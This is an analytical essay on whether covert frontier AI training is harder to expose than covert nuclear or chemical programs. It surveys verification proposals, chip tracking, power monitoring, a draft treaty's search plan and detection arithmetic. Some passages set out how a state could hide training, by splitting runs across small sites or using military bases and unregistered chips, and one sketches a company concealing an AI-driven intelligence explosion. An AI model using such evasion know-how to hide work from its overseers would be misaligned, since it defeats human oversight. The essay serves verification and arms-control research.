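# Whether covert AI development is harder to expose than covert nuclear or chemical programs

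## What it means to expose a covert program

A covert program is work that a state hides from other states, either because an agreement forbids it or because rivals would react if they knew. The familiar examples are weapons programs, such as a uranium plant that inspectors don't know about or a nerve agent line inside a civilian chemical plant. Researchers and some governments now ask how easily covert development of advanced artificial intelligence could be exposed. If states agreed to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, one of them might continue in secret, and the others would want to know beforehand how likely they were to find out.

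The difficulty of exposing covert AI development may affect whether states agree to restrain themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that when checks are weak, a state has less reason to comply because it expects to escape notice. It also has a reason to cheat early, because it expects others to cheat too, and if it does cheat, they are less likely to stop it. This argument assumes that everyone can see the checks are weak, and that governments face either a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does,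 or a situation where each would comply if it trusted the other to.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks commentary on what arms control can teach AI policy, points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, so a state that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to join a monitoring scheme, however good it is.

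### Four tests

Exposing a covert program means getting evidence of its existence, location and activities that is strong enough to convince others and early enough to act on. This definition contains four separate tests: suspicion, location, proof and time.

Suspicion is the weakest form of exposure. A foreign government has some reason to think that a program exists, such as an odd purchase, a tip from an insider, or a group of scientists who stop publishing. Location means that the government can name the site. A right to inspect is of little use without that knowledge. Baker's account of nuclear inspectors' work shows that they depend on this step. They take voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, add their own limited information, identify a suspect site, and only then investigate it.

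Proof is evidence that persuades governments that did not collect it and may not want to act on it. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for AI, but note that its results are harder for third parties to verify. On-site inspection produces evidence that persuades other governments more easily, and they may treat even a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. How much doubt to tolerate is still a political choice. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government's number reflected how much of that uncertainty it would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

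One test of exposure is whether the evidence arrives while it is still useful. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning signs that are "early" as well as "reliable", with "early" meaning before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from the forbidden work. The detection window is the period between the start of a violation and when stopping it no longer helps. Nuclear analysts use a related idea, breakout time, which is how long a state needs to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so.

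These tests can give different results for the same program. A government may suspect a neighbor for years without finding the site, find the site but fail to convince its allies, or convince them too late. A claim that one kind of program is "harder to expose" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the four tests is harder to meet.

### What each kind of program consists of

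A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Enrichment raises that share. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* puts typical reactor fuel at 3.5 to 5 percent, highly enriched uranium at 20 percent or more, and weapons grade at about 90 percent, and calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapon uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. So a state that wants to make its own fissile material in secret must hide either an enrichment plant or both a source of irradiated fuel and a reprocessing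 plant, as well as the people who design the weapon.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They declare what they have and where, and IAEA inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Anything a state should have reported but did not is undeclared. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for these states: to detect diversion of declared material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

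Nuclear inspectors work to a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because that material would need further enrichment first.

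Specialists dispute these values. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a weapon, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to 1 kilogram. The threshold is based on physics, but budgets also help keep it in place. Moore explains that halving the plutonium value would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

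Chemical weapons have no single ingredient like the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Producers make the agent from precursors, the chemicals that go into the final reaction. Many precursors and much of the equipment are dual-use, meaning they also have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans purposes and activities. According to *Three Types of Inspections*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any weapons and production facilities they possess. The OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, collects declarations from the parties and checks them on site.

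The Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by India's national authority (NACWC), defines production facilities largely by their use. Equipment counts as a production facility if it was designed, built or used at any time since 1946 for the final stage of making certain listed chemicals, or others with almost no peaceful use. The building around it counts as well. A photograph of the roof therefore can't establish whether a site is a production facility. For suspicions about undeclared sites, the convention provides for challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at any facility or location that another party names.

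An AI program consists of chips, the data centers that house, power and cool them, and researchers who know how to use them. Compute means computing capacity. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

A training run of that size would take 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the period, about 29 days. Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that peak complete 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Frontier runs have grown since 2024, and one ten times as large would take the same chips most of a year, or 100,000 of them about a month. Because chip models differ, analysts state a stock of chips in H100-equivalents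 (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total performance. Baker and colleagues, who want rules that leave small projects alone, define large-scale use of compute as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

Two further terms describe ways that picture could change. Distributed training spreads one run over chips at several separate sites. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. A FLOP limit is therefore a less reliable measure than a significant quantity, because better training methods can reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability but not the plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect evidence that a model took fewer than some number of operations would not settle whether the limit addresses the danger that worried the parties.

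### Comparisons that need to stay apart

A fair comparison of covert nuclear and AI programs assumes the same access to both, but arguments on this subject often compare a nuclear program under inspection with an AI program that no foreigner may visit. Wasil and colleagues separate methods that a state can use alone from methods that need the other side's consent. National technical means usually refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used without permission; Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers all require access. Other methods, such as chips that report their own location, require rules on hardware. Verification arrangements have mattered greatly in the nuclear case. By Baker's count, the strongest systems have no known major failures, while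 their weaker predecessors missed serious violations.

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with such inspections is in force. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but The Straits Times' account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describes no means of checking compliance. The White House accord with American AI companies provides for an auditor, whose hiring is set for the end of December (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but it is domestic and gives foreign governments no access.

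The closest thing to an international proposal is a September statement by 22 leaders, which asks members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could enable verification. The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between Washington and Beijing to take a long time. Nobody has built an inspection system for AI, so any claim about how well inspectors would expose a covert AI program is a forecast, whereas the nuclear and chemical systems have decades of practice.

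Hiding a program is also easily confused with hiding its progress. The United States and China are both known to develop advanced AI, but either could conceal how far it has got or what a well-known data center is computing. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors must account for the use of known data centers, and they must establish that no one has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. War on the Rocks draws similar distinctions. It treats a secret cluster as a problem of detection, and a run divided among firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. It treats rising efficiency separately because efficiency changes what a run within the limit can produce. Anyone who compares a secret enrichment plant with a secret model inside a famous company is comparing a hidden program with hidden progress,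 and should expect the model to look harder to find.

The size of the state also matters. Baker notes that treaties commit all but ten countries to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Five of the ten (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that may keep their weapons. In these five, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities, which it picks from a list that the state supplies. Its stated objective is to detect the withdrawal of material from those facilities, so a new undeclared enrichment plant in China or the United States would fall outside that objective.

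The IAEA's experience of searching for secret plants comes from states without recognized arsenals, but most writers worry about a covert AI program run by a great power, which could hide it among many lawful data centers. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow did bind great powers, but they mostly limited ready-to-use weapons, which each side could count by satellite and later by inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel in this respect, because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it and must make the same declarations and accept the same inspections as every other party.

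## The case that covert AI is harder to expose

Several writers expect covert AI development to be harder to expose than a covert weapons program. None of them sets out the whole case, and some would reject parts of it, but their arguments come down to six premises:

1. AI needs no material without an innocent use.
2. No test explosion announces success.
3. A data center that trains a forbidden model looks like one that serves customers.
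4. Compute moves freely between permitted and forbidden tasks.
5. Efficiency keeps rising, so a given capability takes less and less compute.
6. A small team may be enough.

A looser version of the view concerns military AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports skeptics' opinion that a general-purpose technology with civilian origins will be exceptionally hard to control. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* calls AI a "system enabler", easily applied to civilian or military equipment and therefore hard to contain. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, adds that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, have such broad abilities that it is cheap to turn a civilian model to military use. These works are mostly about what armies will do with AI that already exists. A limit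 on training is narrower, and a state could in principle break it without fielding a weapon.

### Materials and test explosions

A covert nuclear program needs fissile material, which few lawful businesses handle, while an AI developer buys chips, electricity and network equipment, as many lawful businesses do. Undeclared plutonium in a state under safeguards is itself a violation, but inspectors who found several thousand AI chips would still have to learn what the chips were for.

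AI's civilian uses distinguish it from nuclear technology less than they first appear to. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others, classes nuclear technology as hard to tell from its civilian counterpart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. The remaining difference is that fissile material is rare and inspectors already keep accounts of it, while no international body keeps accounts of AI chips. Civilian uses also don't distinguish AI from chemical weapons, whose precursors have ordinary uses too.

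Rehman (2025) makes the fullest argument about test explosions in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He doubts an assumption often made by people who compare AI with nuclear weapons, that each great power will know how far its rival has got and will recognize the last step before superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. He cites the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the shock over the cost-efficient breakthroughs of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as signs of how badly a government can misjudge its rival's progress.

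Rehman contrasts these surprises with the first Soviet atomic test, conducted secretly in Kazakhstan in 1949. Over the following days and weeks, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the United States had lost its monopoly, and colleagues had to bring them more intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence. He thinks people will recognize it late and in stages, particularly if it doesn't look like what they imagine intelligence to be. He also notes that Cold War negotiators had detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, whereas private companies lead AI development and might make a crucial advance without their own government knowing.

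DeepSeek and Sputnik are examples of hidden progress more than hidden programs. Foreigners knew that DeepSeek was training models and that the Soviet Union was building rockets, but they misjudged how well the work was going. A nuclear test is also late evidence, because the state already has a working device by the time the filters collect anything. Rehman's argument gives good reason to think that success in AI would be harder to prove, but much less reason to think that a covert program would be harder to find.

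### Data centers that look alike

AI training runs and customer-facing AI services use the same kind of data center. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post that its author warns may not meet readers' standards of rigor, applies this to a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The data centers running its powerful internal systems would look very similar to those serving weaker models to the public, and the company would have built most of them before the rapid progress began. Everyone would already know about the construction, so an outsider who pointed to it would reveal nothing new.

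The work done inside the building can also change while the building stays the same. According to War on the Rocks, one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check whether a particular run stayed below an agreed limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the workload is. An operator who switches a cluster from one computation to another loads different software, whereas a chemical producer who switches from a permitted product to a forbidden one has to handle different substances.

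Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take the point about buildings furthest. They ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if each could spend a major state's resources on cheating. In an appendix, they advise governments to prioritize tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centers, and give three reasons.

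The data centers used for covert AI development may be too small to stand out. If distributed training works well, a run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart assume for illustration that this would make the run 30 percent more expensive, and they think a government set on cheating could afford it. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to make it stand out. They concede that the newest chips' cooling equipment might look unusual, but they expect that a determined state could disguise it.

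They also think that the data center is the wrong unit to regulate. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to uses other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their visits in buildings with no AI chips. Governments would also resist opening the buildings that house their classified networks. The chips themselves are comparatively easy to track from the factory onward because their supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

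This appendix only partly supports the view that covert AI is harder to expose. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips, provided it already had the chips. Their advice makes sense only if AI depends on a scarce input that governments can count, smuggling aside, which conflicts with the first premise. Overall, they conclude that verifying many agreements is likely feasible, given strong political will and some participation by the inspected countries.

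### Programs that shrink

The premises about efficiency and small teams concern what a program will need later. Scher and Thiergart argue that because chips and training methods keep improving, a monitoring system must either cover a large share of the world's compute from the start or keep expanding its coverage. They add that research into better training methods is intellectual work that AI might take over fairly early, which could then speed it up. War on the Rocks raises a related problem with reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering. These models can gain new abilities without a new training run, so a rule about the size of training runs would not cover the change.

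How much this matters depends on what the parties to an agreement fear. If they fear a particular capability in itself, more efficient training steadily brings it within reach of smaller and less visible projects. If they mainly fear falling behind, rising efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. Scher and Thiergart say that in this second case it may be enough to watch the actors with large amounts of compute.

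The worry that small teams could develop AI in secret predates today's giant training runs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) said governments had a decent chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence, and proposed international cooperation to reduce the danger of a race. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that surveillance would have to stop every secret attempt by the most powerful governments, when the work might eventually need only a few programmers in a few rooms. The person who replied conceded the point and thought AI agreements would be much harder to verify than nuclear ones, which already had problems. They suggested lie detection as a possible remedy but were unsure that governments would tolerate it.

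*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which a very small group of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. It argues that secrets leak through people, and that software its owners can monitor completely is less likely to leak them. The post is about companies that hide progress from the public, but a state would have more power to impose secrecy and would not need to attract investors.

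The programmers in the 2013 version need hardly any equipment, so there is little for a satellite or a customs officer to notice. The scientists in the newer version have what the author calls "colossal compute budgets", and still need the chips, buildings and power of a large project. Replacing staff with AI removes potential informants but leaves the same physical traces. The author also lists objections to the "harder" view, including that computing and energy on this scale are difficult to hide and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. The author finds these objections reasonable but not decisive, and rates a secret intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast AI-driven progress, as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

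### Why some technologies resist arms control

The premises so far concern what outsiders can see. Vaynman and Volpe have a theory about whether states will let inspectors in to see more. In their theory, an agreement must reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that inspections expose other military or commercial secrets. They argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

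Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It has four components:

- physical characteristics, such as size and shape
- development pathways, meaning whether military and civilian versions need the same equipment and methods
- deployment patterns, meaning where and how each version is used
- conversion speed, meaning how quickly someone can turn the civilian version into the military one

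When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect a violation.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It rises with the number of uses and falls with the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes inspections dangerous to the host because an inspector in a drone factory, for example, may learn about many other weapons and valuable commercial products. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

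The two properties produce four combinations:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Production of fissile material: intrusive inspections of a narrow field |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: agreements mostly fail |

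Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where detecting cheating requires intrusive inspections, but those inspections would reveal more than states can safely disclose.

Missiles are a useful test because they were once hard to distinguish from space rockets and later became easy to distinguish. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets were larger, liquid-fueled, and launched from well-known centers. Each side could tell them apart from above, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the negotiations that limited long-range missiles. Satellites had also improved,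 but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the new confidence in telling them apart to differences between the rockets themselves.

Biotechnology, by contrast, spread through medicine and industry after 1953. Its military and civilian forms were always hard to tell apart because they share microscopic organisms and much of the same equipment. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing system of verification. The commentary also attributes this gap to ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and biodefense.

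Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system has a military purpose would lie deep in its code, so verifying that purpose would require access to its inner workings. Because AI will be built into so many weapons and products, states will fear that even limited access would reveal far more than whether they are complying. Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, and suggest that states regulate what others do with it rather than what they possess. They acknowledge that governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

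Frontier training fits the theory less neatly than military software does. A large cluster is easy to see but hard to tell apart from lawful ones. It scores badly on development pathways, deployment and conversion speed, yet it is also a big industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain. War on the Rocks, which applies the theory to computing clusters, places them uneasily between missile silos and biotechnology. It also says the trade-off could reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage restricts access, its rival becomes suspicious and demands more, and that demand confirms the state's fear. Better analysis makes this worse in one respect, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also extract secrets from that data.

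The forecast for AI rests on few cases. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies in 29 cases, since some technologies changed category over time, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of the five produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but they count it as support for their theory because it lacks working verification. AI is not among the 24 technologies. They exclude technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also hold everything else equal, so a government frightened enough of its rival's AI might accept inspections that they would expect it to refuse.

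### How the premises combine

The theory is about agreements, but it also bears on whether outsiders can find a covert program, because both depend on access. If states refuse inspections, foreign governments have only national technical means, and the outward similarity of data centers becomes a serious obstacle. It would matter much less if inspectors could go inside.

The premises support two different arguments. In the first, a state with a large lawful AI industry uses it as cover, running a forbidden project in buildings that everyone knows about. This argument assumes that data centers look alike, that compute can move freely between tasks, and that inspectors are absent or unable to tell one computation from another. It does not require rising efficiency or a small team, because the project may be as large as its lawful neighbors, although a large staff adds the risk of a leak. Investigators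 may already know where the project is, so their main obstacle is proving that the work there is forbidden.

The other argument is that a covert project could become too small to notice, wherever it is. This would depend mainly on rising efficiency or distributed training, though a small team would also help because fewer people could reveal the project. An inconspicuous site would be enough, even if it didn't resemble a commercial data center, so the argument could apply to countries with little AI industry. But it is a prediction about future methods, and it fails as long as dangerous systems need more chips than a state can gather unobserved.

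Neither argument depends on the absence of a test explosion. The premise about materials matters more to the argument from size. If governments tracked chips from the factory as inspectors track plutonium, a hidden site could exist only if chips were missing from the accounts. But those accounts would not reveal a forbidden run in a declared data center, because no chips would be missing.

The case has fewer premises when AI is compared with chemical weapons. Like AI developers, chemical producers use dual-use materials, work in an industry that reaches into much of the economy, and don't need an explosion to know that their weapon works. Vaynman and Volpe note that states agreed on an inspection system even though chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. They attribute the difference from AI to the fact that chemical weapons belong to specialized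 military units with narrow missions, so inspections reveal little about the rest of an army. The case that covert AI is harder to expose than a covert nerve agent program must therefore rest on how quickly compute can be switched between tasks, the prospect that projects will shrink, and the expectation that armed forces will use AI almost everywhere.

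## The case that covert AI is no harder to expose

People who expect covert AI development to be no harder to expose than covert weapons programs think the equipment is much harder to hide than the computation, though most accept that outsiders can't see what a chip is computing. A state that wants to train a leading model in secret needs thousands of chips from very few factories, somewhere to house, power and cool them, and staff to build and run the site. Any of these could reveal the program, and other governments can watch for all of them at once.

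Three works from 2025 make this case most fully. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which kinds of AI agreement states could verify. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer a draft treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction and want to halt work toward it. Aaron Scher helped write both the Oxford report and the treaty, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford report and the six-layer paper, so agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors would be.

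### Few factories, large sites

The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably runs in only two or three plants. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Monitors at these few places could count new AI chips as they leave the factory and distinguish them from smartphone chips by their large memory and matrix multiplication circuits. The main exception is China, which has a growing supply chain of its own.

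Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the average draw of an American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the transmission lines that supply such a site. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. A data center could also pass for another heavy user of power, so the treaty's designers suggest that inspectors visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants to check that no one has converted them into data centers.

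Building and running a data center involves many workers who are not AI researchers, such as cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and any of them might talk. The AI researchers are few enough to track. Scher and colleagues add up the contributors credited on six well-known models, get 2,708, and estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But a small group of experts also means that fewer people must keep the secret.

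AI costs far more to develop than cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe class as hard to limit through arms control. Harack and colleagues note that someone can build a cyber weapon with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas training even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars when they wrote.

### Searching for undeclared sites

A government can easily show inspectors a data center, but showing that it has no others is harder. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this problem. Intelligence agencies would compare what a state declares with what they can learn for themselves, and inspectors would account for the known supply of chips, since each chip they find doing permitted work leaves fewer that could be missing.

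Suppose a country has received a million H100s and inspectors account for 95 percent of them. A hidden project could then have at most 50,000 from that supply. This limits the project, but 50,000 H100s could still complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Secret chip production would make the count even less reliable. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that money and skilled people committed to known factories are not available for secret ones.

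The MIRI treaty would make this accounting mandatory. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until monitors certified their destruction.

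The search for undeclared chips would go from large clusters to small ones. Monitors would aim to cover clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty gives states 120 days to declare everything, but the search plan allows two years to find the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking on another country, depending on the size of the cluster:

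| | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to complete 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | no use | no use |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | no use | no use | no use |
| Chip sales records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
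| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |

The ratings are the treaty designers' judgments, and no one has tested them in a real search. By these ratings, satellites and power data work well for finding 10,000 chips but poorly or not at all for 1,000. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find a 1,000-chip site, yet one could finish a forbidden run in 12 days. Below 10,000 chips, the search depends on sales records, inspectors and informants.

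Inspectors would also need permission to enter. The treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. As drafted, either could veto an inspection of its own territory, a serious weakness in a system meant mainly to reassure those two governments about each other. Both governments would keep running their own intelligence efforts, and a veto would presumably make the other side more suspicious.

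Scher and colleagues concede that it is a significant challenge to give justified confidence that a country has no secret state AI project running on undeclared chips, because its government might sabotage its own search for them. They doubt that foreign intelligence could always see inside military facilities. They also accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on entirely new kinds of AI.

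Better methods would make all of this harder. By the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so monitors who started with clusters of 10,000 chips would have to find clusters of about 1,100 after two years. The treaty therefore bans research into more efficient training and into training spread across unmonitored sites. Research is harder to watch than a data center, and if the ban fails, the hardware checks weaken too. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could hold a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that societies have time to prepare defenses before others can build equivalent ones.

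### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even a complete register of chips would not reveal a forbidden run in a declared data center, and Harack and colleagues admit that satellites and spies can't reliably determine from outside whether one is happening. The state that operates the data center would have to help prove what its chips are doing.

It would be reluctant to do so if the proof gave away its secrets, which is why Vaynman and Volpe expected AI agreements to fail. Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider technology that lets one party check another's data without seeing it. Their own scheme works as follows:

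1. While the chips work, the system produces short strings called cryptographic commitments. Each one fixes a piece of data, such as a model or its training code, without revealing it.
2. The operator later brings the actual data to a neutral data center that both governments have helped to build and secure. The commitments show whether it is the same data.
3. Software there tests whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

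Security features in some existing AI chips could produce the commitments, as could new devices in the data center's network. Either way, inspectors would have to check the equipment and then keep monitoring it for tampering.

Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for difficult conditions. They assume that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss, that training methods may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Assuming such conditions makes their conclusion about declared data centers more robust. It adds less support for undeclared ones, where the scheme still relies on intelligence and chip accounts.

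Baker and colleagues combine several methods of this kind. Their six layers are:

- security features built into the chips, which could record traces of what the chips do
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- analog sensors, which measure things like power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place
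- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They intend each layer to work alone if necessary, and to cover both declared and undeclared computing. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. The other three layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, whereas the MIRI plan relies on them for the largest sites.

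The six layers may offer less protection against a hidden site than their number suggests. A sensor can only monitor the chip it is attached to. The technical layers can help find a hidden site indirectly, for example if an inspection shows that registered chips are missing, but they reveal little about chips that were never registered. The other layers are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Harack and colleagues are skeptical of whistleblowers and interviews when the stakes are high, because a government can choose loyal staff and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation.

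### How much several methods add

Weak methods can still be effective together. Suppose satellites would miss a certain hidden site with probability 0.5, chip records with probability 0.6 and informants with probability 0.7. These figures are invented for illustration. If the methods fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the probability that all three miss the site is

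0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

At least one method would then detect the site 79 percent of the time, although the best single method would detect it only 50 percent of the time.

But a state that knows about all three methods will plan against them all, and one decision may weaken several. A state that builds on a military base has an innocent explanation for the new building, a reason to keep inspectors out, and staff who are used to secrecy. If a state acquired its chips before anyone kept records, neither sales data nor later checks of the register would reveal them.

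Suppose careful states run half of covert programs and careless states run the other half. The three methods miss a careful state's site with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and a careless state's site with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45. Their average miss rates are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but the chance that all three miss the same site rises from 21 percent to 36 percent. For careful states' sites, it is 68 percent. Averages from past cases could therefore make a monitoring system look much better than it would be against a well-prepared great power.

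Adding detection methods still helps. However closely their failures coincide, the chance that all three miss a program can't be higher than the chance that the best one does. Hiding a program from one method may even make it easier to find with another. If a state splits a project among many small sites, satellites are less likely to detect them, but more people have to know about the project.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, independently of the others, together they flag about 14 percent. Among 1,000 innocent data centers, that is roughly 143 false alarms, which would take about seven years to clear at the MIRI treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year. Inspectors could inspect only sites that at least two methods flag, but then they would miss more real violations.

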